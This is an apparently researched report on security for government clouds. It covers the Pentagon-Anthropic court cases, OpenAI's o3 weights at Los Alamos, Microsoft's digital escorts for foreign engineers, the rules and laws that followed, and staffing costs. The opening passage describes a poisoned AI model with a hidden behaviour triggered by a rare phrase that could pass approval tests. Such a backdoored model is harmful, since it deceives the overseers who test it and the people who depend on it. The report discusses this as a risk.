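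By then the Pentagon had changed its argument. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers later told the California court that the department was really concerned about "model poisoning", rather than real-time access. In that scenario, Anthropic would deliberately train a harmful behaviour into the next version and deliver it through the normal update process.

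A classified network offers no special protection against a poisoned model. The tests before approval might catch one, but they can only sample its behaviour, and a model that misbehaves only after a rare phrase could pass them all. Reviewers can read the source code of a storage service, but nobody can yet read billions of weights in the same way and confirm that they contain nothing harmful.

The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. The judge found no basis for suspecting that the company planned sabotage, and noted that many of the department's other technology suppliers could also slip an unwanted function into an update. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over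 Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that its motives did not matter under the 2018 law. The absence of a kill switch did not settle the matter either, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and the department cannot use models that "remain trapped in amber".

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that opinion, had made the same point at the hearing in May. He told Anthropic's lawyer it hardly mattered whether one considered the current model or the one the military would need in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department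 of War*.

The two sides are closer on the technical question than the litigation suggests. Anthropic's claim that it lacks control over a model after deployment has held up well. The Pentagon is right that this gives no assurance about the next version, but the same is true of any other developer it might use. The department can protect itself somewhat from a bad update by keeping the old model running while it tests the new one, though this protection weakens as the old model falls behind.

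### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI's models also run on a classified network, but on a government laboratory's own computer rather than in a commercial cloud region. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the New Mexico lab that designs and maintains nuclear weapons.

The weights seem to have arrived by hand. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), whose reporter visited the laboratory. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the passage.

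The delivery was apparently not a transfer across an air gap, because Venado moved to a secure network only in August, about three months later, according to Vox. The guards and locks were probably there to stop someone stealing the weights on the way. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, and that researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it.

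The Albuquerque Journal reported that the original plan was to give up to 15,000 scientists access to the installed models. These scientists would be users, who can send the model questions but cannot copy its weights. The laboratory's August announcement did not say who administers the weights, or whether OpenAI's staff kept any access after the installation. Since the laboratory runs Venado, its system administrators can probably reach the files, unless OpenAI encrypted them so that the laboratory cannot read them. Replacing o3 with a newer model would now mean bringing another set of weights onto the classified network, and the laboratory's staff would have to install it or let someone from OpenAI in to do it.

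## What happens when the permitted staff cannot fix a problem?

When a government region breaks in a way its operators do not understand, the cloud provider faces a choice between its own permitted staff and an outsider who knows the system better, which is a smaller version of the choice at Los Alamos.

Suppose a storage service in such a region starts losing track of files, and the engineer who wrote the faulty component lives in Hyderabad. The region's operators meet the citizenship and screening requirements, but none of them has worked on that component. They can restart it or go back to last week's version. If neither helps, the provider has to find a way to get the engineer's knowledge to them.

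### Four escalation paths

| Path | Who understands the action | Who carries it out | What the outside expert sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inside the permitted group | The expert | The same expert | No outsider is involved |
| Advice from cleaned-up logs | The outside expert, and the operator if the advice is clear | The operator | Edited records |
| Dictated commands | The outside expert, and often nobody else | An authorised person who types them | Whatever the typist shares |
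| Direct supervised access | The outside expert, and the supervisor if qualified | The outside expert | The live system |

The safest option is to find someone who knows the component and already has permission to enter. The person making the repair then understands it, and no outsider learns anything about the system. Such a person can be hard to find. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that when an underlying cloud service has a problem, only the people who work on that service know enough to fix it. A provider could hire or train citizens for every service, but it would need enough of them to keep someone on call at all hours.

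On the second path, the operators copy the relevant logs, remove customer data and passwords, and send the rest to the engineer in Hyderabad. The engineer replies with a diagnosis, or corrects the code and sends the correction through the usual review and testing. The operators decide whether to act on the advice. This can be slow, because the engineer usually needs more than the first set of logs, and whoever cleans them may delete a line the engineer needs. An outsider can also learn something about how the system is built, even from cleaned logs. AWS's practice of reproducing a fault on separate test hardware is similar, since it also brings the problem out to the expert.

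With dictated commands, the engineer joins a call and tells an authorised person what to type. This is much faster, because the engineer can see a result and immediately try something else. It also means that one person understands the command and another runs it. The authorised person is formally in control and could refuse, but in practice they have no grounds for refusing if they cannot understand the command.

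Under direct supervised access, the engineer operates the system while an authorised supervisor watches and can cut the connection. The supervisor sees a harmful command at about the moment it runs, which may be too late to prevent the damage.

This order from safest to riskiest assumes that the authorised people on each path are equally skilled. An expert who watches someone else type may well catch more problems than a novice who types whatever commands arrive by chat. Microsoft's arrangement for the Defense Department used dictated commands, and by several accounts many of the people typing them were close to novices.

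### Why Microsoft created digital escorts

A digital escort is an authorised person who lets a remote expert work on a restricted system, usually by entering the expert's commands. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used such escorts for nearly a decade to let engineers abroad, including in China, help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems at IL4 and IL5. The department's rules for those levels barred access by any foreign person.

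When Microsoft began selling cloud services to the government, many of the engineers who kept Azure running worked in India, China and the European Union. The company assigned Indy Crowley, a senior programme manager whom colleagues called the "FedRAMP whisperer", to reassure officials about this.

Crowley told ProPublica he had argued to FedRAMP's leaders that a global workforce added little risk. He once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had written the code in a product from another supplier, such as IBM. The official could not say for certain, and Crowley thought the government should treat the cloud the same way it treated such products.

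He had a point about the code, since foreign programmers write much of it. But their changes normally go through review and testing before they reach a live government system, while a command dictated during a support call can skip most of those checks.

Defense Department officials pressed harder than other customers, asking who would be "behind the curtain" and suggesting that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Crowley said the extra labour would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government, and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

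People inside Microsoft disagreed about the idea. Tom Keane, then the vice president in charge of Azure, embraced it because it would let the company grow quickly, according to a former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy. That employee opposed it as too risky and says Keane and Crowley dismissed the objection. Crowley does not remember the discussion, and Keane did not respond to the reporters. Pradeep Nair, another former vice president, said he helped develop the concept and that it let Microsoft "go to market faster".

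Microsoft began using escorts around June 2016, when it received FedRAMP authorisation for highly sensitive data. It first hired them through contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. A Lockheed project manager doubted that people hired at the pay Microsoft had set would have the "right eyes" for the job. As the government business grew, Microsoft turned to other subcontractors, including the staffing company Insight Global.

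### How a session ran

When a Microsoft cloud product needed attention, an engineer, for example in China, opened a ticket to take on the work, and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall, installing an update or searching logs for the cause of a fault. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort copied and pasted them into the government's system.

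Insight Global had about 50 escorts. One of them told ProPublica anonymously that the team handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers and developers in China. The total was probably considerably higher, since this figure leaves out other staffing companies and Microsoft's staff elsewhere, including those in India and the European Union who also worked on the department's cloud.

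In January 2025, Insight Global advertised for more escorts at $18 to $28 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but the advertisement listed particular technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Many escorts had recently left the military, which had already put them through the clearance process.

The hiring makes sense if the shortage is of people with permission to enter. A Secret clearance was more than the Defense Department then required for IL4 work, so on paper they were unusually well vetted, but their clearances did not show whether they could recognise a dangerous firewall change.

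### What the escorts could not judge

The anonymous escort said the team trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious, "but we really can't tell". An engineer could, for instance, supply an update that let an outsider into the network. The escort was sure somebody would eventually catch such an update, but did not know whether that would be before it did damage.

Erickson, who had worked on the escort system and broadly defended it, agreed on the main point. His agreement matters because one person's complaint about a job would be fairly weak evidence alone. He said that if an engineer supplied a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious, the escort would not know. A script is a file of commands, and its author can call it anything, so someone has to read it and understand the system it will run on to find out what it does.

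Training could not easily close the gap. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical skills and trained new employees on Microsoft's security policies, but the escort said the work varied too much for anyone to learn it on the job. An escort might handle a firewall on one ticket and a storage fault on the next, with a different specialist giving instructions each time.

Erickson described a narrower purpose for the escorts. They were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information, and an escort who suspected something could end the session and file a report. A person with modest technical skills can do much of that, because a list of names and Social Security numbers on a screen is easy to recognise, but judging whether a command is safe is much harder. Escorts also could not stop engineers from learning how the federal cloud was set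 up, because the engineers needed those details to do the work.

This arrangement was modeled on in-person escorts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, had long recommended that a cleared employee accompany any repair worker who lacked a clearance or citizenship. In a server room, the escort can see the visitor reach for the wrong cabinet or pocket a disk. Even for these visits, NIST wanted the escort to be "technically qualified". Microsoft still required its escorts to have clearances but was much less strict about their technical qualifications.

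Using engineers in China made the weakness more serious. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies could hardly resist a direct request from their security services. Those services might place an officer in one of the engineering jobs or question an engineer already working there. David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of DISA, said the arrangement paired someone the department did not trust with someone who was "not really capable".

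Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer attacked a government system. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, wondered whether escorting might explain some past intrusions, but offered no evidence. The case against escorting is that an attack would have been easy to attempt and hard for the escort to notice.

### Microsoft's and DISA's defence

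Microsoft mainly argued that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". Escorts with the right clearances and training did the hands-on work. A company spokesperson also told Fox News that everyone with privileged access had to pass federally approved background checks.

DISA made much the same argument after establishing that escorts existed. It said experts under escort gave "guidance and recommendations" to authorised administrators, who performed the tasks. The department used escorts only in some unclassified environments, for difficult problems that needed a specialist.

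The claim about direct access seems accurate, and the restriction helps somewhat, because an engineer who never holds a login cannot explore the system unsupervised or keep a password for later. But "recommendations" suggests that the escort evaluates the engineer's commands before running them. If the escort pastes in a command without understanding it, the result is the same as if the engineer had typed it.

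Microsoft also pointed to an internal process called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States checked whether requests were safe. (This is different from the Customer Lockbox described earlier, where the customer decides.) Microsoft said it also used automated reviews to look for vulnerabilities in code, and assumed that anyone with access to live systems could pose a risk, wherever they were. Nair added that Microsoft or the government could detect problems through audit logs, which record activity on the system, and he considered the remaining risk "minimal".

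These safeguards could matter more than the escort, because the people behind them may understand the commands. It is hard to know how much the safeguards caught, because Microsoft would not explain how Lockbox worked and has published no figures on refused requests or stopped sessions. Logs help most after the event, when an investigator can use them to find that a script ran at 14:05 and then analyze it. Erickson's summary was more modest than Nair's. He said an escort did not prevent a foreign developer from doing bad things but did provide "a recording and a witness".

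There was also a legal argument about what counts as "access." Microsoft followed the rule if the word means holding the controls, which the foreign engineers did not do. But they had a great deal of access if it includes seeing details of the system and deciding what happens on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the arrangement an unacceptable risk, but said in August 2025 that Microsoft had designed it to comply with contracting rules.

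### What Microsoft told the government

Microsoft said that it had disclosed the escorts and that the government had approved them. Both statements were true in a limited sense. Cloud providers regularly submit System Security Plans, and ProPublica obtained the one that Microsoft sent to DISA on 28 February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document, in several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access", Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access to Azure Government.

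Microsoft's plan did not say that the non-screened personnel included foreign citizens working abroad, or that the screened operator might work for a staffing company. It also did not mention the company's operations in China. An official could easily have pictured a new Microsoft employee in Virginia who was still awaiting a background check and working under a more senior colleague's supervision.

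DISA accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of digital escorts. He blamed the failure partly on officials "not asking the perfect question" and said that Microsoft should admit it had been wrong. But anyone who asked who the non-screened personnel were and where they worked would have learned of the arrangement.

An outside assessor might have asked about the engineers under escort. Microsoft had hired the company Kratos to assess its compliance, as FedRAMP requires, and said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee claimed that Microsoft was in effect paying for approval. Kratos strongly denied this and said its work determined whether a provider had documented its controls accurately. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew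 that the escorted engineers could be foreign.

Even at DISA, few people knew about the programme. A spokesman there contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found no one who recognised the term. Microsoft then told the reporter that DISA should search a particular document for the word "escort", and the agency acknowledged the practice a few days later.

Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had already complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others connected with the company, then closed the case that August and referred it to DISA's management. Schiller's complaint included theories about a conspiracy between Microsoft and the Chinese government, for which ProPublica found no support, and these may have made the accurate part easier to dismiss. The anonymous escort says they also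 raised the skills problem with Microsoft several times, most recently in April 2025.

### The same practice in the Government Community Cloud

A week after the first report, Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud. This service is separate from Azure Government and has FedRAMP approval for moderate-impact data. Parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments have used it, including the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which used it for criminal and civil investigations.

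Microsoft's legal position was probably easier here, because FedRAMP has no nationality rule that using escorts would get around, but the security concern was much the same. Coker said that a foreign intelligence service could use what it learned from such systems to move towards more sensitive ones.

Microsoft again said it had described the escorts in its FedRAMP documents, and again would not say whether those documents mentioned China. It promised the service's government customers "similar steps" to those it had just taken for the Defense Department.

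Among other providers, AWS said it did not use staff in China to support federal contracts, and Oracle said much the same. Neither statement rules out escorted engineers in other countries. Google said its public-sector business had no digital escort programme, and that staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements supported its sensitive systems. That describes the first escalation path. But Google's documentation allows escorted sessions for some packages of controls, so its claim to have no escort programme may apply only to the most sensitive packages.

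### July to September 2025

The first article appeared on a Tuesday. By Friday, Hegseth had written on X that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. Hours later, Microsoft's communications chief, Frank Shaw, announced that no China-based engineering teams would provide technical assistance for the department's cloud. This was narrower than what Hegseth had called for. Microsoft did not say who would replace those teams, or whether it would keep using escorts for engineers in other countries.

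In a July memo, Hegseth also ordered the department's chief information officer to issue further guidance within 15 days and its intelligence under secretary to review cloud providers' personnel security and insider-threat programmes (Department of Defense, 2025). After two weeks of review, MeriTalk reported, Hegseth announced that the department had stopped using Chinese nationals to service its clouds. He sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, a milder step than a "cure notice", which can lead to the loss of a contract.

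By then Hegseth's department had moved away from a ban on all foreign engineers. In August, it told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers "may be deemed an acceptable risk" for infrastructure support, depending partly on their country of origin. They would be able to view systems but not operate them. Microsoft's original arrangement also kept the engineers from operating the systems, so the view-only condition would not have prevented much of what had alarmed Hegseth.

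The September 2025 edition of the department's cloud security guide turned this position into rules, ProPublica reported. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" could work on the department's cloud systems. Escorts had to be technically qualified in the particular code, system or technology involved. Providers had to keep detailed logs that identified the escort and the person escorted, including that person's country of origin, and recorded the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

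So the engineer in Hyderabad could still help, as long as a qualified escort was present.

The qualification rule probably changed the work more than the nationality rule did. Before, a provider could hire almost anyone with a clearance. Now it needs someone who can follow what the expert is doing, in every technology where it wants outside help. Such people are scarce for the same reason permitted experts are. Following an outsider's work is still easier than doing without the outsider, because checking a repair usually takes less knowledge than devising it. A competent storage engineer may not know why files are disappearing, but can see that the proposed fix also opens a connection to an unknown server.

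A lot depends on how strictly assessors interpret "technically qualified". If a short course and a certificate are enough, the escort from Insight Global might qualify and still be unable to read the script.

The logging rule puts the escort's name and the engineer's name in one record. Otherwise, when an escort enters an engineer's commands, the system may record only the escort's account, and an investigator would have to match the commands with a ticket and a Teams call to find out who wrote them. Having both names in the record also makes it practical to search for everything a particular engineer dictated.

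### Section 1692

Congress then put part of the ban into law. Section 1692 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, restricts access to the department's cloud systems by people connected with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to ProPublica, the section covers direct and indirect access.

Accounts of the section differ on what connection to an adversary country it prohibits. ProPublica described a ban on anyone "based in" such a country. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a summary for government contractors, said the test was citizenship and that supervision by a US citizen made no difference. The Defense Department's inspector general has since begun work in response to the act, and the full title of its *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026) specifies contractors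 "located in" countries of concern.

A citizenship test and a location test exclude different people. A Chinese citizen with a green card who works in Seattle is a US person, and the department's older rules would have let her work at IL4 and IL5. She would fail a citizenship test but pass a location test. The reverse is true of an American engineer in Microsoft's Shanghai office. He is a US citizen, but people in China can put pressure on him.

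The citizenship version comes from Representative Elise Stefanik's (2025) *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, which proposed that no citizen of a "foreign country of concern" could maintain, operate, use or receive information about a Defense Department cloud system, even with an American supervisor. Its literal wording would also exclude an American who still holds Iranian citizenship. GovWin IQ's summary follows that wording closely, perhaps because Congress kept it or because the summary relied on the earlier draft. The title of the inspector general's audit is some evidence that the ban is based on location, although an audit need not cover everyone a law bans. A provider that keeps out both groups is safe on either reading.

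Stefanik's definition of indirect access also affects the safer escalation paths, because it included obtaining information about a system's configuration, network design, security controls or performance, and it named access logs. Under such a rule, an operator who removed every customer's name from a log and sent the rest to a Chinese citizen for advice could still break the law. Stefanik's ban would close all three paths that rely on an outside expert if the expert is a citizen of a country it covers. It would not apply to the engineer in Hyderabad if she is an Indian citizen.

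### What the investigations found

The Defense Department began two inquiries and ordered an audit, but it has published almost nothing about the results. In August 2025, Hegseth's office said it had finished reviewing technology companies' use of foreign personnel and had identified "a series of possible actions", which it would not describe. Hegseth then announced a second investigation, into whether Microsoft's engineers in China had compromised national security, including whether they had put anything unknown into the code. He also required an outside audit of the escort programme.

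In December, the department did not answer ProPublica's question about how the investigation and the audit were going. On its podcast in July 2026, ProPublica said the Pentagon would not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

The silence is hard to interpret, because the department would have good reasons to keep a discovered intrusion secret and might be slow to announce that a search had found nothing. Malicious commands from years ago would also be difficult to find, especially if the old logs did not identify the engineers.

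The 2026 act lets Congress raise this question by requiring the defence secretary to brief the congressional defence committees by 1 June 2026 and annually for three more years, with updates on security incidents and on how well the controls work. No public account of the first briefing seems to have appeared. The inspector general's audit, which began in March 2026, may eventually provide one, since that office publishes many of its reports.

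### European sovereign clouds

European governments have a similar problem, but the foreigners they worry about are often American. A sovereign cloud limits foreign control over a customer's data and the service itself, and the large US providers now sell several versions in Europe.

Microsoft chose a form of escorting for its European cloud. In June 2025, a month before the digital escort story, it announced a feature called Data Guardian. When Microsoft engineers outside Europe need remote access, staff who live in Europe approve the request and watch the session live. The system records the session in a log designed to reveal tampering. This is closest to direct supervised access, and it raises the same doubt about how much the person watching understands.

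AWS relies more on the first path. It has said that employees who live in the EU control day-to-day operations and support for its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, and that it intends to move gradually to EU citizens. It has also promised authorised staff there a copy of the source code they would need to maintain the service if they lost contact with the rest of the company. They can then look for a fault without asking the person who wrote the code, though they may take longer to find it than that person would.

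In France, the company that operates a cloud can be different from the one that makes its software. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software, and Thales's subsidiary S3NS runs Google's. Employees of Bleu and S3NS operate the clouds, but Microsoft and Google write the software. When a fault lies deep in the software, the French operators presumably have to send the American company a description and logs, then test whatever fix it sends back.

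## What does it cost to run a cloud this way?

Microsoft turned to escorts because a workforce of US citizens looked too expensive, but it has not published an estimate of what that workforce would have cost. Outsiders can work out part of the answer from price lists, release notes and government data on clearances. A provider that restricts its operators pays for extra staff and for separate buildings and machines. Its customers pay higher prices and get some new services late or not at all. The higher prices presumably cover part of the provider's spending, so adding the two together would count some of the money twice.

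### Prices for identical machines

The table compares products that a customer can buy in both kinds of region. The prices for AI machines, each with eight Nvidia accelerator chips, come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The model price comes from *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list for a service that runs AI models and charges by the token, a short piece of text. The price for an ordinary AWS server comes from Holori's *AWS c7g.4xlarge Price*, a third-party copy of AWS's prices. The Azure server prices come from Microsoft's *Fast and highly scalable data exploration service*.

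| Product | US commercial price | Government price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS machine with eight B300 chips, per hour | $112.32 | $117.00 | 4.2% |
| AWS machine with eight B200 chips, per hour | $98.84 | $102.96 | 4.2% |
| AWS c7g.4xlarge server, per hour | $0.580 | $0.6936 | 19.6% |
| Azure L8as v3 server in Virginia, per hour | $0.624 | $0.752 | 20.5% |
| Azure E2a v4 server in Virginia, per hour | $0.126 | $0.126 | 0% |
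| GPT-5.4 on AWS, per million output tokens | $16.50 | $19.80 | 20% |

A premium of about 20% is common, but the premium on AI machines is much smaller. For a customer who runs a B300 machine all year, the 4.2% premium comes to about $41,000. The AWS prices are from April to August 2026, and the Azure prices are from August 2025.

The price difference depends heavily on which commercial region is used for comparison. The L8as v3 costs $0.780 an hour in Azure's government region in Texas, which is 25% more than in the commercial region in Virginia but only 4% more than in the commercial region in Texas ($0.749).

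Prices also differ a lot between regions that have no US-citizen rule. In *GovCloud (US-West)*, the price-tracking company CloudPrice ranks that region 17th cheapest of 36 AWS regions for a basket of common machines, at 10% above the cheapest. Its *GovCloud (US-East)* ranks the eastern region 27th, at 17.8% above the cheapest, so nine AWS regions are more expensive than both. On Bedrock, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super model costs 20% more in GovCloud than in the main US regions, but AWS charges the same higher price in Ireland and Mumbai, and even more in London.

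### What the premium pays for

A 20% premium therefore reflects at least four things, so it doesn't show that US-citizen operators cost 20% more. The provider has to staff the region, spread its fixed costs over fewer customers, and pay for audits and paperwork that commercial customers never ask for. The premium also includes margin, since a defence contractor who is legally required to use a government region can't easily take the work elsewhere.

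Microsoft's software prices suggest that the government premium also reflects a general pricing policy. For its data-analysis service, Microsoft adds a software charge to the server price, and that charge is 25% higher in every government region. Microsoft's *Innovate anywhere with Azure* lists the same 25% premium on a security service for servers. Two unrelated products are unlikely to each cost exactly 25% more to run. The E2a v4 has no premium in Virginia, although the same screened operators presumably look after it.

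AWS's prices are also hard to explain by staffing alone. It charges 4% more to reserve the chips and 20% more for a model that runs on chips. The chip premium may be low because hardware makes up most of the cost of an AI machine, so extra labour adds little in percentage terms. But AWS also adjusts its reservation prices according to supply and demand, and the gap could widen or close at the next update. The premium is at best a rough guide to what customers pay for the whole arrangement.

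### Missing and late services

Some products are not for sale in a government region at any price. CloudPrice counts 772 of AWS's 1,424 server types (54%) in the western GovCloud region and 561 (39%) in the eastern one. The biggest gaps are in recent Intel-based servers. The nationality rule can't explain all of the missing server types, because AWS doesn't offer every type in every commercial region either.

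Microsoft says it aims to match Azure's services in Azure Government, but it keeps a long list of exceptions. Some of the missing features are for security. Advanced Threat Protection isn't available for MySQL and PostgreSQL databases, and Azure Lighthouse, which lets one company manage another's cloud resources, lacks just-in-time access. A customer that moves to Azure Government for stricter control over Microsoft's staff may therefore have less control over its own contractors.

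Moving to the government cloud also takes work that the hourly price doesn't include. Microsoft writes most of its technical documentation for ordinary Azure, and many services have different web addresses in the government cloud, so developers have to check their code and settings. They can't transfer their existing monitoring logs to it.

For AI hardware, the delay varies. AWS first offered its eight-chip B200 machines in Oregon in May 2025, and AWS (2026) announced them for GovCloud almost a year later, on 6 May 2026. The newer B300 machines reached GovCloud in about five months, from November 2025 to April 2026. At that point Oregon was the only commercial region that had them, according to devamazonaws' *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026), a repost of AWS's notice. Since GovCloud got the B300 before most commercial regions, a provider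 can avoid a long wait by making the government region a priority.

AI models show a similar pattern. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and Microsoft listed it as new in Azure Government by April 2026, a delay of five months or less. In August 2026, AWS's Virginia region offered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Of these models, GovCloud had only GPT-5.4, though the Oregon region didn't have all of them either. AWS says GovCloud customers can also use models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

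Some customers can use a model in the region only after it has the right government authorisation. In its newsletter for the second half of June 2026, AWS (2026) announced that several models in GovCloud had received FedRAMP High and IL4/5 authorisation and, as a separate item, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had arrived. A civilian contractor with ordinary data might start using a new model on the day it arrives, while a military customer waits for authorisation.

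To get around the smaller choice of models, an application in GovCloud can send a request to Bedrock in a commercial region and receive the response. AWS says customers may do this even for live applications if they accept the compliance consequences. But the prompt and response both leave GovCloud, so the customer gives up the US-citizen restriction for the data it sends to the model.

Delays are hardest to measure in the classified regions. Microsoft leaves its Secret and Top Secret clouds out of its list of missing features and tells customers to ask their account team. One case with public dates is OpenAI's o3, which was running on the classified network at Los Alamos about four months after its April 2025 release. That is fast for classified computing, but OpenAI had started planning the installation before the release, and installing a model may be easier at a laboratory with its own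 supercomputer than in a shared cloud region.

### Waiting for a clearance

A new operator for a Secret region has to wait more than half a year on average. ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with clearances, reported the latest figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations. For employees of private companies, they are:

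| | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

The decision takes longer than the investigation. Hiring more investigators would therefore help less than one might expect.

Other official figures are much shorter. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, reports averages of 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret in *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*. These averages cover the whole government but leave out the slowest tenth of cases, whereas DCSA's new figures include all cases. A cloud provider should plan with DCSA's longer figures, since its own applicants may be among the slow cases.

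The trend is unclear. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* shows that the average time for a Top Secret investigation has fallen from 157 days to 60, again excluding the slowest tenth. But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The Defense Department's Tier 3 rule for IL4 and IL5 came at the end of that quarter, so operators of government regions may now be waiting for investigations too.

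The council estimates that about 80% of people in federal vetting start work on a preliminary decision, before vetting is finished, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. The preliminary decision is based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. It may let a new engineer start some work, but it doesn't necessarily give them access to a classified system.

A provider can avoid most of the wait by hiring someone who already has a clearance. DCSA takes about two days to approve a vetted worker's transfer between organisations within the Defense Department's system, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A newcomer takes 197 days, so employers have a strong reason to poach cleared staff from one another, which shifts the shortage between employers without reducing it.

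### What cleared staff earn

ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026) put average total pay in 2025 at $107,439 for people with a Secret clearance and $126,839 for Top Secret. People who also had access to sensitive compartmented information averaged $139,261. Those who had passed a polygraph earned nearly $30,000 more than those without one.

These figures compare cleared people with one another, so they don't show how much more a person earns with a clearance than without one. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* (2026), a job-board article, notes that federal wage data doesn't isolate this premium. IBM's *Working in the security clearance world* suggests 5–15% for lower clearances and 15–25% for Top Secret, but it presents these ranges as general trends and gives no supporting data.

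Even the pay gaps between clearance levels partly reflect other factors. In the survey, cleared workers in and around Washington earned about $20,000 more than those elsewhere, and experience also had a large effect. If Top Secret jobs cluster near Washington and go to older staff, some of the apparent premium is for location and seniority. There seems to be no pay comparison for US citizens without a clearance, who were until recently the typical operators of a government region.

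### Filling one seat at all hours

The cost depends more on how many people a provider needs than on what each one is paid. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so staffing one position around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. If each is away a fifth of the time, on holiday, in training or ill, the number rises to 4.2/0.8 = 5.25.

A global cloud team gets round-the-clock cover fairly cheaply because engineers in Seattle, Dublin and Hyderabad can each work ordinary days and someone is nearly always on shift. The same engineers look after every commercial region. A government region can use only engineers who are permitted to work on it, and if they all live in the United States, some of them have to work nights.

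The number then grows with the number of specialist teams. Suppose a provider has 100 services, each with its own experts, and wants a permitted expert on each at all hours. It needs 525 people. Senior IT staff in the ClearanceJobs survey averaged $147,300, so their pay would come to about $77 million a year. (A rule that two authorised people must act together would double the headcount.)

This overstates the need in some ways. Many of a provider's engineers are already US citizens and could cover the government region alongside their usual work. On-call engineers can also sleep at home, so three or four people may be able to share a rota that would need five if they worked at a desk. On-call work is less convenient for a classified region, because the engineer may have to drive to a secure building before looking at the fault.

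Small services are the main difficulty. A big storage service produces enough work in a government region to keep a permitted team busy, but a minor service might need its specialist there only twice a month for three hours each time, or 72 hours a year. With a dedicated seat, the provider would pay more than $770,000 for that work, or over $10,000 an hour.

Using escorts greatly reduces the staff needed, because one escort can serve any team. If all 100 services were that small, they would need 7,200 hours of escorted work a year, which averages less than one session at a time. Keeping three escorts on duty around the clock would cover nearly all overlapping sessions and take about 16 people instead of 525. Escorts also earned far less than specialists, at the $18 to $28 an hour that Insight Global advertised, so even a manager who was careful about security could find the idea attractive.

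But the saving depends on escorts being interchangeable, and the Defense Department's 2025 qualification rule makes them less so. If the 100 services fall into ten areas of technology, and each area needs its own qualified escort at all hours, the provider needs ten seats and about 53 people. This is still a tenth of the full number, but these escorts must be skilled, and the provider can no longer hire them at $18 an hour.

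A provider can also leave a small service out of the government region. That may explain some gaps in the catalogues, although neither AWS nor Microsoft gives staffing as a reason.

### A second set of buildings

Each of AWS's six government and classified regions needs its own machines and network, and a customer at one level can't use idle machines at another.

This makes spare capacity more expensive. Suppose that each customer uses ten servers on average, with a standard deviation of five, and that customers' needs vary independently. A region with 10,000 customers uses 100,000 servers on average, and a reserve of two standard deviations adds 1,000, or 1%. A region with 100 customers uses 1,000 servers on average, and the same two-standard-deviation reserve adds 100, or 10%. Real government regions may need a larger reserve, because a crisis can make many agencies busy at once.

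Amazon announced its largest commitment to these regions in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025). Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. It planned to break ground in 2026 but gave no completion date. If Amazon invests the full amount, the cost will be about $38 billion per gigawatt.

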